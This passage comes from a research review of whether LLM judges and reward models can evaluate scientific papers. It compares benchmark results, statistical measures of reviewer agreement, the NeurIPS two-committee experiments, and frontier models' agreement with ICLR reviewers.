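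| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted) | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do better overall, but the best models of each kind are practically tied. Skywork ranks first because of the questions section, where it and a larger model from the same series scored above 85% and no other model in the main results reached 62%. GPT-4o did badly even though its scores had helped to produce the answer key. It was given criteria when it produced those scores, which may explain part of the difference.

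On reasoning, the result reverses and prompted models do better than reward models on average, but much of their advantage comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Huang and colleagues report that most reward models scored near 70% and prompted models above 90%, but Gemini was the only prompted model to score that high. The others scored between 70% and 80%, and Skywork's small reward model, at 78.7%, did slightly better than GPT-4.1.

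The prompted models got all these scores by choosing among answers they saw together. When the same models scored each answer separately, GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6 to 53.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6 to 40.8, largely because they gave several answers the same score and the test counts a tie for first place as an error. Counting ties as errors is too strict for papers, since ICLR's reviewers choose from only six ratings and often give two papers the same one. But reviewers rate papers one at a time, so a model's success at choosing among answers is weak evidence of how well it would fill in a review form.

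Models trained specifically as judges had even more trouble with a change of format. Skywork-Critic-8B, a generative reward model, gave an invalid response 69% of the time when it had to choose among four answers and 74% when it had to score them. Huang and colleagues think such models had overfitted to choosing between two answers. If training to judge doesn't carry over from two chat answers to four, we can't assume it carries over to papers.

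Huang and colleagues also planted factual errors or harmful statements in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of them as the answers grew longer, especially when they were in the middle. An older Skywork reward model was less affected by length but was best at spotting errors near the end. In another experiment, reward models trained on short answers did about as well on the benchmark as those trained on long ones. Both results are some evidence that RewardBench results for reward models apply to papers. However, the planted errors were self-contained, and a reviewer often has to connect distant parts of a paper.

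### Research reports and research ideas

The reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench* resemble papers more closely, because they draw on sources to answer a research question. Most are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues compared only reports on the same question whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, so a judge couldn't do well by preferring the longer one. On pairs of reports, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 91.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.9%, and the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, 68.1%.

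Prompted models appear to be the clear winners on this test, but it may favour judges that resemble Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which produced the answer key by scoring the reports against detailed criteria. People who had doctorates or were studying for one then removed the items on which they completely disagreed with these two models.

The result also depends on showing both reports together. When prompted models scored them separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by 25 points on average, mostly because they gave nearly every report an 80 or an 85. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, dropped from 81.3% to 52.5%, well below Skywork's reward model. However, when the reports were shown together, changing their order moved accuracy by as much as 7 points.

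*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test that uses labels from experts. The researchers had language models propose hypotheses on the questions addressed by recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked each preprint's authors to rate five of the hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated hypotheses for feasibility, probability of being true, and novelty. Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and tested judges on 5,000 of the pairs.

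| Judge | Method | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (Llama) | scoring | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (Qwen3) | scoring | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| o4-mini Deep Research (prompted) | scoring | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research (prompted) | comparing | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted) | scoring | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted) | comparing | 58% | 60% | 53% |

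The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2-8B tops RewardBench 2 but did hardly better than chance here. Prompted models did somewhat better when they compared two ideas directly, although their verdicts changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning. When the prompted models scored ideas separately, they gave so many the same middling rating that their accuracy mostly fell below 50%.

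Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. It reached 62 to 69% in biology and 62 to 67% in social science, above every other judge they tested. So training helped only when the data came from scientists judging research ideas. These ideas are far shorter than papers, and each pair addresses the same research question, so even this test is in some ways easier than comparing two submissions.

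### A reward model for scientific writing

Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained a judge for several kinds of scientific text and compared it with general reward models and prompted models on the same items. They trained it on two tasks. The first is evaluating related-work sections, for example checking whether a sentence that cites a paper is consistent with that paper. The second is rating peer-review comments, for example on how clearly they tell the authors what to do. People provided some of the labels for these comments, and the rest are synthetic.

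They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 58,700 items. Each prompt includes the criteria, the permitted scores and an example for each score. The model writes its reasoning and then a score. It gets 1.5 points for the right score and 0.5 for a permitted but wrong one, and it loses 0.5 if it gives none. There is a further deduction if the response is much too short or too long.

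In a second stage, the model rereads the criteria and its own reasoning before it gives a final score. It earns 1 point for correcting a wrong score and 0.5 for keeping a right one. It loses 0.5 if its score stays wrong and 1 if it abandons a right score. Şahinuç and colleagues call the model SciRM after the first stage and SciRM-Ref after the second.

They also tested the judges on two tasks not included in the training. In the revision task, the judge decides whether a rewritten paragraph follows an instruction and improves on the original. In the novelty task, it reads two summaries of a paper's novelty, one written by people and one by a language model, and decides whether their verdicts match.

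| Judge | Related work | Review comments | Revisions | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciRM-Ref (trained on the first two tasks) | 83% | 69% | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 (prompted) | 83% | 59% | 80% | 74% |
| o3-mini (prompted) | 79% | 60% | 84% | 78% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (general reward model) | 78% | 53% | 80% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B (general reward model) | 68% | 45% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 76% | 49% | 73% | 71% |

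On all four tasks, both prompted OpenAI models scored at least as high as the two general reward models, and Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained as a judge, beat the larger DeepSeek-GRM. If a lead on chat benchmarks carried over to scientific text, we would expect the reward models to score higher. The comparison is incomplete because Şahinuç and colleagues tested only general reward models that write out their assessments, not the kind that outputs a single number and leads RewardBench.

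SciRM-Ref's clearest advantage is on review comments, where it scores 9 points higher than o3-mini. On revisions, which it was not trained on, it scores 6 points lower. Şahinuç and colleagues also trained a version without two of the criteria for review comments, including grounding, which is how clearly a comment identifies the part of the paper it refers to. GPT-5.2, o3-mini and even the small Qwen3-8B did better than this version on grounding, so SciRM-Ref's advantage depends partly on having been trained on the criterion it is judging.

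The novelty results are weak evidence about any of these models. The set has only 76 pairs of summaries, and in 56 of them the verdicts match, so a judge that always answered "same" would score 74%, the same as GPT-5.2 and SciRM-Ref. None of the four tasks requires a judge to read a whole paper and decide how good it is.

### What RewardBench can support

On RewardBench in 2024, trained models judged chat answers better than prompted models did, which is a reason to try training a judge. But RewardBench can't show that prompted models are worse at judging papers. In tests on research reports and scientists' ratings of ideas, the best prompted models did better than the leading reward models when they compared texts directly, but fell behind or lost most of their lead when they scored each text separately. RewardBench also doesn't test whether a judge's ratings are too high or too low. Weng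 and colleagues' conclusion about peer review must therefore be based on tests with actual papers and reviewers' ratings.

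## What agreement with human reviewers means, and how far humans agree with each other

Tests on actual papers usually compare a judge's scores with the ratings of the paper's human reviewers, but those reviewers often disagree. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, found that two reviewers' overall ratings of the same ICLR 2024 paper differed by 1.4 points on average, more than the one-point gap between a marginal rejection (5) and a marginal acceptance (6). A judge's result therefore depends partly on how much the reviewers disagree. On some measures, a judge that hardly distinguishes between papers does better than a human expert.

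### Error measures

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's score and the reference, which is normally the mean of the reviewers' ratings. If a judge gives three papers a 6 each and their mean ratings are 5, 6.5 and 3, it misses by 1, 0.5 and 3 points, so its MAE is 1.5. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each miss before averaging, which gives 3.4 here, with most of that coming from the third paper.

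Both measures combine two kinds of error, which are scoring papers too high or too low overall and failing to tell them apart. Qin and colleagues tried ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding instructions to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided cut the model's MAE from 1.53 to 0.94, but its ranking of the papers did not agree more closely with the reviewers' ranking.

A human reviewer's error is harder to measure, because nobody knows a paper's true quality. Weng and colleagues use proxy error, the distance between the rating of one randomly chosen reviewer and the mean rating of the paper's other reviewers. A single reviewer had a proxy MAE of 1.16 and a proxy MSE of 2.34, and their trained judge, CycleReviewer, had lower errors on both. Lower proxy errors don't imply that such a judge is better than a human reviewer, and a simple model of reviewing shows why.

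### How a judge with no insight can beat a human

Suppose that reviewer *j*'s rating of paper *i* is the paper's quality plus some noise that is peculiar to that reviewer:

$$r_{ij} = q_i + e_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(q_i) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_{ij}) = 2$$

The model assumes that the noise is zero on average, so reviewers are unbiased, and that one reviewer's noise is unrelated to another's. Each paper has four reviewers. Proxy error compares a judge with the mean of three of them, and averaging three ratings reduces the noise variance from 2 to 2/3. Every judge's squared error includes this remainder, however good the judge is:

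$$E\big[(s_i - \bar r_i)^2\big] = E\big[(s_i - q_i)^2\big] + \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The fourth human reviewer has a squared error of 2 + 2/3, or 2.67. A judge that gives every paper the average score has a squared error of 1 + 2/3, or 1.67, where the 1 is the spread in quality. A judge that gives every paper its true quality as a score still has a squared error of 0.67.

| Judge | Squared error | Correlation with the mean of the other three |
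|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| The same reviewer, with each rating moved two-thirds of the way to the average | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| A judge that gives every paper the average score | 1.67 | none |
| A judge that knows the true quality | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| The same judge, scoring 1.5 points too high | 2.92 | 0.77 |

The judge that gives every paper the same score has an error more than a third lower than the human's, although it doesn't distinguish between papers at all. A human reviewer could halve their error by moving every rating towards the average, without learning anything about the papers. The judge with perfect knowledge has a larger error than a human if its scores are too generous.

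In this model, giving every paper the average score beats one human reviewer whenever the noise variance is larger than the quality variance, or equivalently, whenever the correlation between two reviewers is below 0.5.

With real ratings, too, giving every paper the average rating would probably produce a smaller error than a single human reviewer does. Qin and colleagues trained a small text model to predict the mean rating of ICLR 2024 papers. It had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.79 and explained 37% of the variance. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply that giving every paper the average rating would produce an MAE of about 1.0, below the 1.16 that Weng and colleagues report for one human reviewer. Both teams used ICLR 2024 papers, but their samples and reference scores differ slightly.

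### Rank correlation and the agreement ceiling

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order in which two judges put the papers. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. Adding two points to all of one judge's scores, or halving the gaps between them, does not change it, so a judge with a high rank correlation can still be far too generous. The correlation also depends on the sample, because a mixture of excellent and hopeless papers is easier to rank than a set of borderline ones.

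The noise model gives an upper limit on the correlation. The correlations here are Pearson correlations, but rank correlations would be only slightly lower if quality and noise are normally distributed.

$$\text{two reviewers:}\quad \frac{1}{1+2} = 0.33$$

$$\text{true quality and one reviewer:}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2}} = 0.58$$

$$\text{true quality and the mean of four:}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2/4}} = 0.82$$

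The last two figures are upper limits on agreement. Even a judge that scored every paper at its true quality could correlate at most 0.58 with one reviewer's ratings and at most 0.82 with the mean rating of four reviewers.

A comparison between a language model and a human reviewer is fair only if both are measured against the same reference. In this statistical model, a human reviewer would correlate at 0.47 with the mean of the other four. A language model that correlated at 0.45 with that mean would agree with it slightly less than the human reviewer would, even though 0.45 is well above the correlation of 0.33 between two individual reviewers.

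### Two committees for the same papers

The best evidence on how inconsistent reviewers are comes from two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. They describe the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021).

The chairs for 2021 repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They chose 10% of papers at random, assigned twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs to each, and randomly divided the reviewers and chairs between two copies of the paper. The committees didn't know about the experiment, but the papers' authors did and were told to answer each set of reviews independently.

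| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean ratings | 0.55 | 0.59 |

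About half of the papers NeurIPS accepted would have been rejected if a different committee had reviewed them. Committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, two committees reviewed the same submissions, and one recommended 29 as orals or spotlights while the other recommended 25, with 3 in common. An LLM judge's failure to pick out orals is therefore weak evidence that it judges papers badly.

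The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that the 2021 committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers when the withdrawn ones are excluded.

Many of these differences were over borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers for an explanation and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

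The experiment is probably an imperfect measure of reviewers' noise, because authors sometimes wrote detailed replies only for the copy with higher ratings. On 50 papers, they commented only on that copy.

### Measures that use decisions

Decision accuracy is the share of papers on which the judge and the conference make the same decision. A high score can mean little, because in the NeurIPS results a human committee scored about the same as a rule that rejects every paper. If we treat one 2021 committee as the judge and the other's decisions as correct, the judge was right about 77.0% of papers, and rejecting every paper would have been right about 77.3%. In 2014 the figures were 74.1% and 73.8%.

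Macro F1 is harder to inflate in this way. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for accepting and one for rejecting. Each is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it makes that decision) and recall (what share of the papers that deserved that decision it found). On a scale of 0 to 100, the second committee of 2021 scores 67, while rejecting everything scores 44. Macro F1 still depends on the judge's threshold for acceptance, so a judge that ranks papers well but accepts too many will score badly.

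Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each accepts papers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. For the 2021 committees, kappa is (0.770 − 0.649)/(1 − 0.649), or 0.34. Rejecting every paper gives a kappa of zero.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how often two experts agreed on whether reviewers' comments were correct. On 568 comments by human reviewers, they agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, because one verdict was so common that they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. For comments by language models, agreement was only three percentage points higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was about four times as high, at 0.47. Gwet's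 AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the human reviewers' comments and 0.84 for the language models' comments.

AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. A judge that gives every paper the same score gets 0.5, and raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC. But AUROC can't reach 1 when the decisions are noisy. If quality and noise in the model above are normally distributed and the conference accepts the 27% of papers with the highest mean ratings, a judge that knows the true quality would have an AUROC of about 0.90, and a human reviewer from outside the committee would have about 0.73.

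Huang finds that reviewers' mean ratings predict ICLR's decisions with an AUROC of 0.93. That figure is not a fair target for an outside judge, because area chairs see the ratings when they decide.

Coarse scores also lower AUROC, since each tie counts as only half correct. On ICLR 2026 papers, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra using their ratings, but 0.66 and 0.72 using their percentiles.

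### Agreement among reviewers elsewhere

Reviewers for journals agree about as weakly. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 agreement figures from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Half of the figures were intraclass correlations. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between papers, and in the noise model it equals the correlation between two reviewers. These 35 figures and nine ordinary correlations averaged 0.34, close to the model's 0.33. The other 26 figures were kappas, which averaged 0.17.

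The true average may be lower. When Bornmann and colleagues assumed that the underlying level of agreement was the same in every study, which gives large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. Larger studies found less agreement, and the team suspects that small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement. Neither the academic field nor hiding the authors' names made a significant difference.

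Measured agreement between ICLR reviewers varies widely. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between reviewers of the same ICLR 2026 paper, over 112,180 pairs of ratings from before the authors' replies. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found a rank correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer and the mean of the other two, across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027. In the noise model, that corresponds to about 0.15 between two reviewers. But it also cites a figure of 0.41 between two reviewers at ICLR 2025.

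From the correlation *r* between two reviewers, one can calculate the highest correlation that a perfect judge could reach with the mean of *k* reviewers:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

| Reviews | Between two reviewers | Ceiling against one reviewer | Ceiling against the mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, before authors' replies | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| NeurIPS 2021, estimated from committee means | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
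| Journals, average of studies | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| ICLR 2025 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Huang's NeurIPS estimate assumes four reviewers per committee; with three, it would be 0.32. All four correlations between reviewers are below 0.5. When the correlation is that low, a judge that gives every paper the average score has a lower squared error than one human reviewer. The ceilings differ so much that a correlation of 0.4 with one reviewer would be nearly perfect on ICLR 2026's early ratings but only moderately good on ICLR 2025's.

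### Where the noise model fails

The model assumes independent noise, which is wrong for final ratings because reviewers read one another's reviews and discuss the paper. Kargaran and colleagues, cited by Huang, found that disagreement falls by 9 to 10% after the authors reply. That drop seems too small to explain the whole difference between 0.18 and 0.41, so the samples or the reviewers probably also differed.

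Discussion may increase agreement among reviewers without bringing their ratings closer to the paper's true quality. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' mean ratings rose only from 0.575 for the initial ratings to 0.586 for the final ones. If discussion had corrected many individual mistakes, the correlation should have risen more.

Cortes and Lawrence's figures also suggest that reviewers on the same committee may have shared errors. They divided the variance of the 2014 ratings into 1.28 for quality on which reviewers agree, 1.27 for each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper, and 0.24 for how harshly the reviewer marks in general. After removing the last part, they expect a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers, and they call this consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But the 0.55 is a correlation between committee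 means, for which their model implies about 0.75 with three reviewers on each side. Because the observed correlation is lower, members of a committee seem to have agreed with one another more than with the other committee.

Huang had a similar problem estimating committees' disagreement from ordinary ICLR ratings. His simulated pairs of committees for 2017 to 2025 differed on 20 to 25% of decisions. When he tested the method against the NeurIPS experiment of 2021 with four reviewers, the simulated committees agreed more often than the real ones had. Shared errors could explain this, but so could differences between area chairs, which the simulation left out.

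Noise also varies with the subject and the reviewers. Qin and colleagues estimate the reliability of the mean human rating at 0.73 for papers on generative models and 0.60 for papers on AI ethics and society. The ceilings on a judge's correlation with the mean rating are the square roots of these numbers, 0.85 and 0.78, so a judge could do worse on ethics papers just because reviewers agree less about them. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews of grant proposals and found less disagreement between reviewers of the same gender, although most of the effects it measured were small.

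Some disagreement isn't noise. Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who regard low agreement as a sign that an editor chose reviewers with different expertise. If a theorist praises a proof and an experimentalist complains about weak tests, both may be right, but the average of their ratings won't show that.

The assumption that reviewers are unbiased is the hardest to test. If most reviewers overrate fashionable topics, the model counts that preference as quality, and a judge that shares it gets a better score. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. Their decisions would be consistent but not correct. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 414 of the papers accepted in 2014 and found that the correlation between reviewers' ratings and citations after seven years was 0.05, which was not significant. Ratings did predict citations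 among rejected papers, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

### Which measures show that a judge can tell good papers from bad

Rank correlation and AUROC are the most useful measures, because a judge can't do well on them just by scoring every paper near the average or getting the overall level of scores right. A convincing test also needs a human reviewer measured on the same papers against the same reference, and scores fine-grained enough to avoid many ties. Macro F1 and kappa can expose a judge that rejects every paper, but they also penalise one that ranks papers well with a badly placed threshold.

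A low MAE or MSE is evidence of insight only if it is clearly lower than the error from giving every paper the average score. Having a lower error than a single human reviewer is not enough. Accuracy should likewise be compared with the accuracy of always choosing the more common decision. Error still matters if a conference plans to apply a fixed threshold to a judge's scores, because a generous judge would accept too many papers.

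A judge that reaches the agreement ceiling has only reproduced what reviewers have in common. Agreement among language models is even weaker evidence that they recognise good research. On a sample of 60 papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a correlation of 0.49 between the ratings of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers, but the models' ratings correlated with the humans' at only 0.15. Testing whether a judge recognises good research rather than reviewers' habits requires evidence other than ratings, such as verified errors or independently reproduced results.

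## How closely general-purpose models agree with human reviewers

When prompted to judge recent conference papers, most leading models give accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, though not reliably. Some rate nearly every paper too high. The most useful tests use papers from ICLR 2026, because many current models finished training before the conference made its decisions and so can't have learned them.

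### Accepted papers, rejected papers and orals

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, made up of 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers. They matched the three groups by topic so that a model couldn't do well just by favouring a fashionable subject. They also removed the decision from each PDF and switched off web search. Each model reviewed each paper once, using a prompt that contained ICLR's advice to reviewers and its six permitted ratings from 0 to 10. The human reference is the mean of the reviewers' ratings for each paper.

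| Median rating | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Poster | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5.33 |
| Oral | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, by margins far too large to be due to chance. None of them rated orals significantly higher than posters, although human ratings of the two groups clearly differed.

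Several facts weaken this failure as evidence against the models. Area chairs see the reviewers' ratings when they choose the orals, so human ratings are bound to correlate with that choice. The models also had a coarser scale. A model that would have rated a typical poster 5.6 and a typical oral 6.4 had to give both a 6, whereas the mean of several human ratings can fall between whole numbers. In addition, the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 hardly agreed on which papers deserved an oral or a spotlight. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez caution that the result doesn't prove that the models cannot recognise excellent research.

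The study reports no AUROC, but we can calculate it from the Mann-Whitney statistics. Each statistic counts the pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUROC. The study describes 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but its published statistics and p-values fit 100 and 50. Assuming the smaller sample, the AUROC is 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the mean human rating. The human figure is close to the 0.93 that Huang found for ICLR, which supports this assumption.

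The models also used less of the scale. Human reviewers gave some papers a 0 and others a 10, but no model gave either score. GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings did not differ significantly from the reviewers' on rejected papers and posters, but they were lower on orals, as expected of judges that keep to the middle of the scale. Gemini rated all three groups higher than the reviewers did. It gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which the prompt defined as "accept, good paper".

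### How close scores can go with weak predictions

Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, compared three models with human reviewers on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 subject areas. They mainly study how a paper's wording affects its score, but this comparison uses the papers as submitted. The models read each paper's text without figures, appendices or authors' names and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

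The reference is the same as for proxy error: the average rating of a paper's reviewers, leaving one out. The researchers compared the omitted reviewer and each model with this average. After rescaling all the scores to run from 0 to 1, they calculated alignment for each paper as

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - |s_{\text{judge}} - s_{\text{others}}|$$

and averaged it over the papers. An alignment of 0.9 therefore means that the judge misses by a tenth of the scale, or roughly one point out of ten.

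| Judge | Alignment | Average miss, in points out of ten | AUROC for acceptance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.882 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.215 |
| One human reviewer | 0.835 | 1.7 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.811 | 1.9 | not reported | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.791 | 2.1 | not reported | 0.238 |
| The average rating for every paper | about 0.89 (estimate) | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

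Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to those of the other reviewers than a human reviewer's were, yet its AUROC for predicting acceptance was only 0.71. Both results are possible because a judge can do well on alignment, as on MAE, by scoring every paper near the average.

The last row estimates how well that strategy would work if a judge gave every paper a 4.4. The estimate uses the ICLR 2026 ratings in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, where accepted papers had a mean rating of 5.18 and rejected ones 3.65. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the judge would miss the other reviewers' average by about 1.1 points, assuming that ratings are roughly normally distributed. Its alignment would be about 0.89, slightly higher than Claude's. The same calculation gives about 0.85 for a single human reviewer, close to the 0.835 that Vasu and colleagues measured, so the estimate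 is probably not far off.

Claude could thus have achieved its high alignment without any special insight. Its ratings averaged 4.7, near the human level. GPT-5.5 was harsher, averaging 3.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 5.3 and was the least consistent. When the models reviewed the same papers ten times, Gemini's ratings of a paper had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for the other two.

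The Brier scores are a better test. Vasu and colleagues converted each model's ratings into probabilities of acceptance. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), so lower is better. Half of the papers were accepted, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.250. Claude improved on this by 0.035 and GPT-5.5 by only 0.007. GPT-5.5 had a higher alignment than Gemini but a slightly worse Brier score.

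By the noise model's estimate, Claude's AUROC of 0.71 is somewhat better than one expert would achieve if their rating had no influence on the decision, which is the fair human comparison. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a correlation of 0.18 between reviewers at ICLR 2026. With that correlation, the noise model gives an AUROC of about 0.64 for such an outside reviewer and about 0.83 for a judge that knew every paper's true quality. These estimates depend on the noise model's assumptions and on ratings from before the authors' replies.

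### Scores that are too high

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5 rated 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions 6.8 on average, while the human reviewers rated them 4.3. Two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-235B, each averaged 7.9. The researchers had collected the papers before the authors' revisions appeared on OpenReview, so improvements made in response to the reviews cannot explain the difference.

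GPT-5 gave the rejected papers an average rating of 6.4, above ICLR's acceptance threshold. A conference that relied on GPT-5's ratings would have accepted most of the papers its reviewers rejected. The ratings were this high even though the prompt included the previous year's statistics, perhaps because ICLR had since changed its rating scale.

Despite this inflation, GPT-5 ranked the papers surprisingly well. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 and a Pearson correlation of 0.62 with the reviewers' mean ratings. The Spearman correlation was −0.02 for Llama and 0.09 for Qwen, so their ratings contained almost no information about which papers the reviewers preferred. The gap between accepted and rejected papers was 1.53 points in the human reviewers' ratings, 0.87 in GPT-5's and close to zero in those of the two open models.

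The correlation of 0.60 is surprisingly close to the ceiling of 0.68 calculated from ICLR 2026's early ratings, but it comes from only 50 papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a correlation of only 0.15 for two other models on 60 papers. Part of the difference is that the 0.15 is a correlation with individual reviewers, and a correlation of 0.60 with the mean of four reviewers corresponds to only about 0.37 with one of them. The rest may come from the models, the prompts or chance, since both samples are small.

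A much larger study found weaker agreement, though it tested only open models. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, collected 28,033 papers and 77,845 reviews from OpenReview and gave the full texts to nine models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The models' average ratings ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. Their ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 2.1 points for the most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, and 3.4 points for the least accurate, Llama 3.3 70B. Correlations with the human ratings were all below 0.16.

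The models' errors were much larger on papers that reviewers rated poorly. The models missed by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers rated between 0 and 3, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on those rated between 7 and 10. These figures aren't enough to support Akella and colleagues' claim that the models do a decent job on highly rated papers, because a judge that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would produce nearly the same pattern. It would miss a paper rated 2 or 3 by five or six points and one rated 7 or 8 by at most one point.

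The models also reported a confidence of 8 or 9 out of 10 almost regardless of the size of their error, so their confidence scores did not show when they were likely to be wrong. Human reviewers' confidence varies more, and in this dataset they tend to be less confident when they give very high or very low ratings.

Two smaller studies show how much a correlation depends on the choice of papers and model. Tomić (2026), in *Utility and Trustworthiness of Generative AI in Peer Review*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, review 99 ICLR papers three times each. Its scores explained 38% of the variance in the human scores, a correlation of 0.62, the same as GPT-5's. But Tomić selected papers from three levels of human rating, which makes them easier to rank, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is as good a judge as GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini also scored papers higher than the reviewers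 did.

But a wide spread of ratings doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Kumar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Circle*, also chose 50 ICLR 2024 papers with a broad range of ratings. They divided the reviewing among several agents built on open models, with roles such as critic, literature expert and reproducibility checker. The correlation with human scores was still below 0.25, and for some scores it was negative. Kumar and colleagues advise against using the system to rank papers.

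### Which weaknesses models and reviewers raise

Two judges can give a paper the same score for different reasons, so some studies also compare their written criticism. Research on this began with GPT-4. In 2024, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. About 31% of its comments on the Nature papers and 39% of those on the ICLR submissions overlapped with a human reviewer's, close to the overlap between two human reviewers. The same year, Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer into The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research and writes it up.

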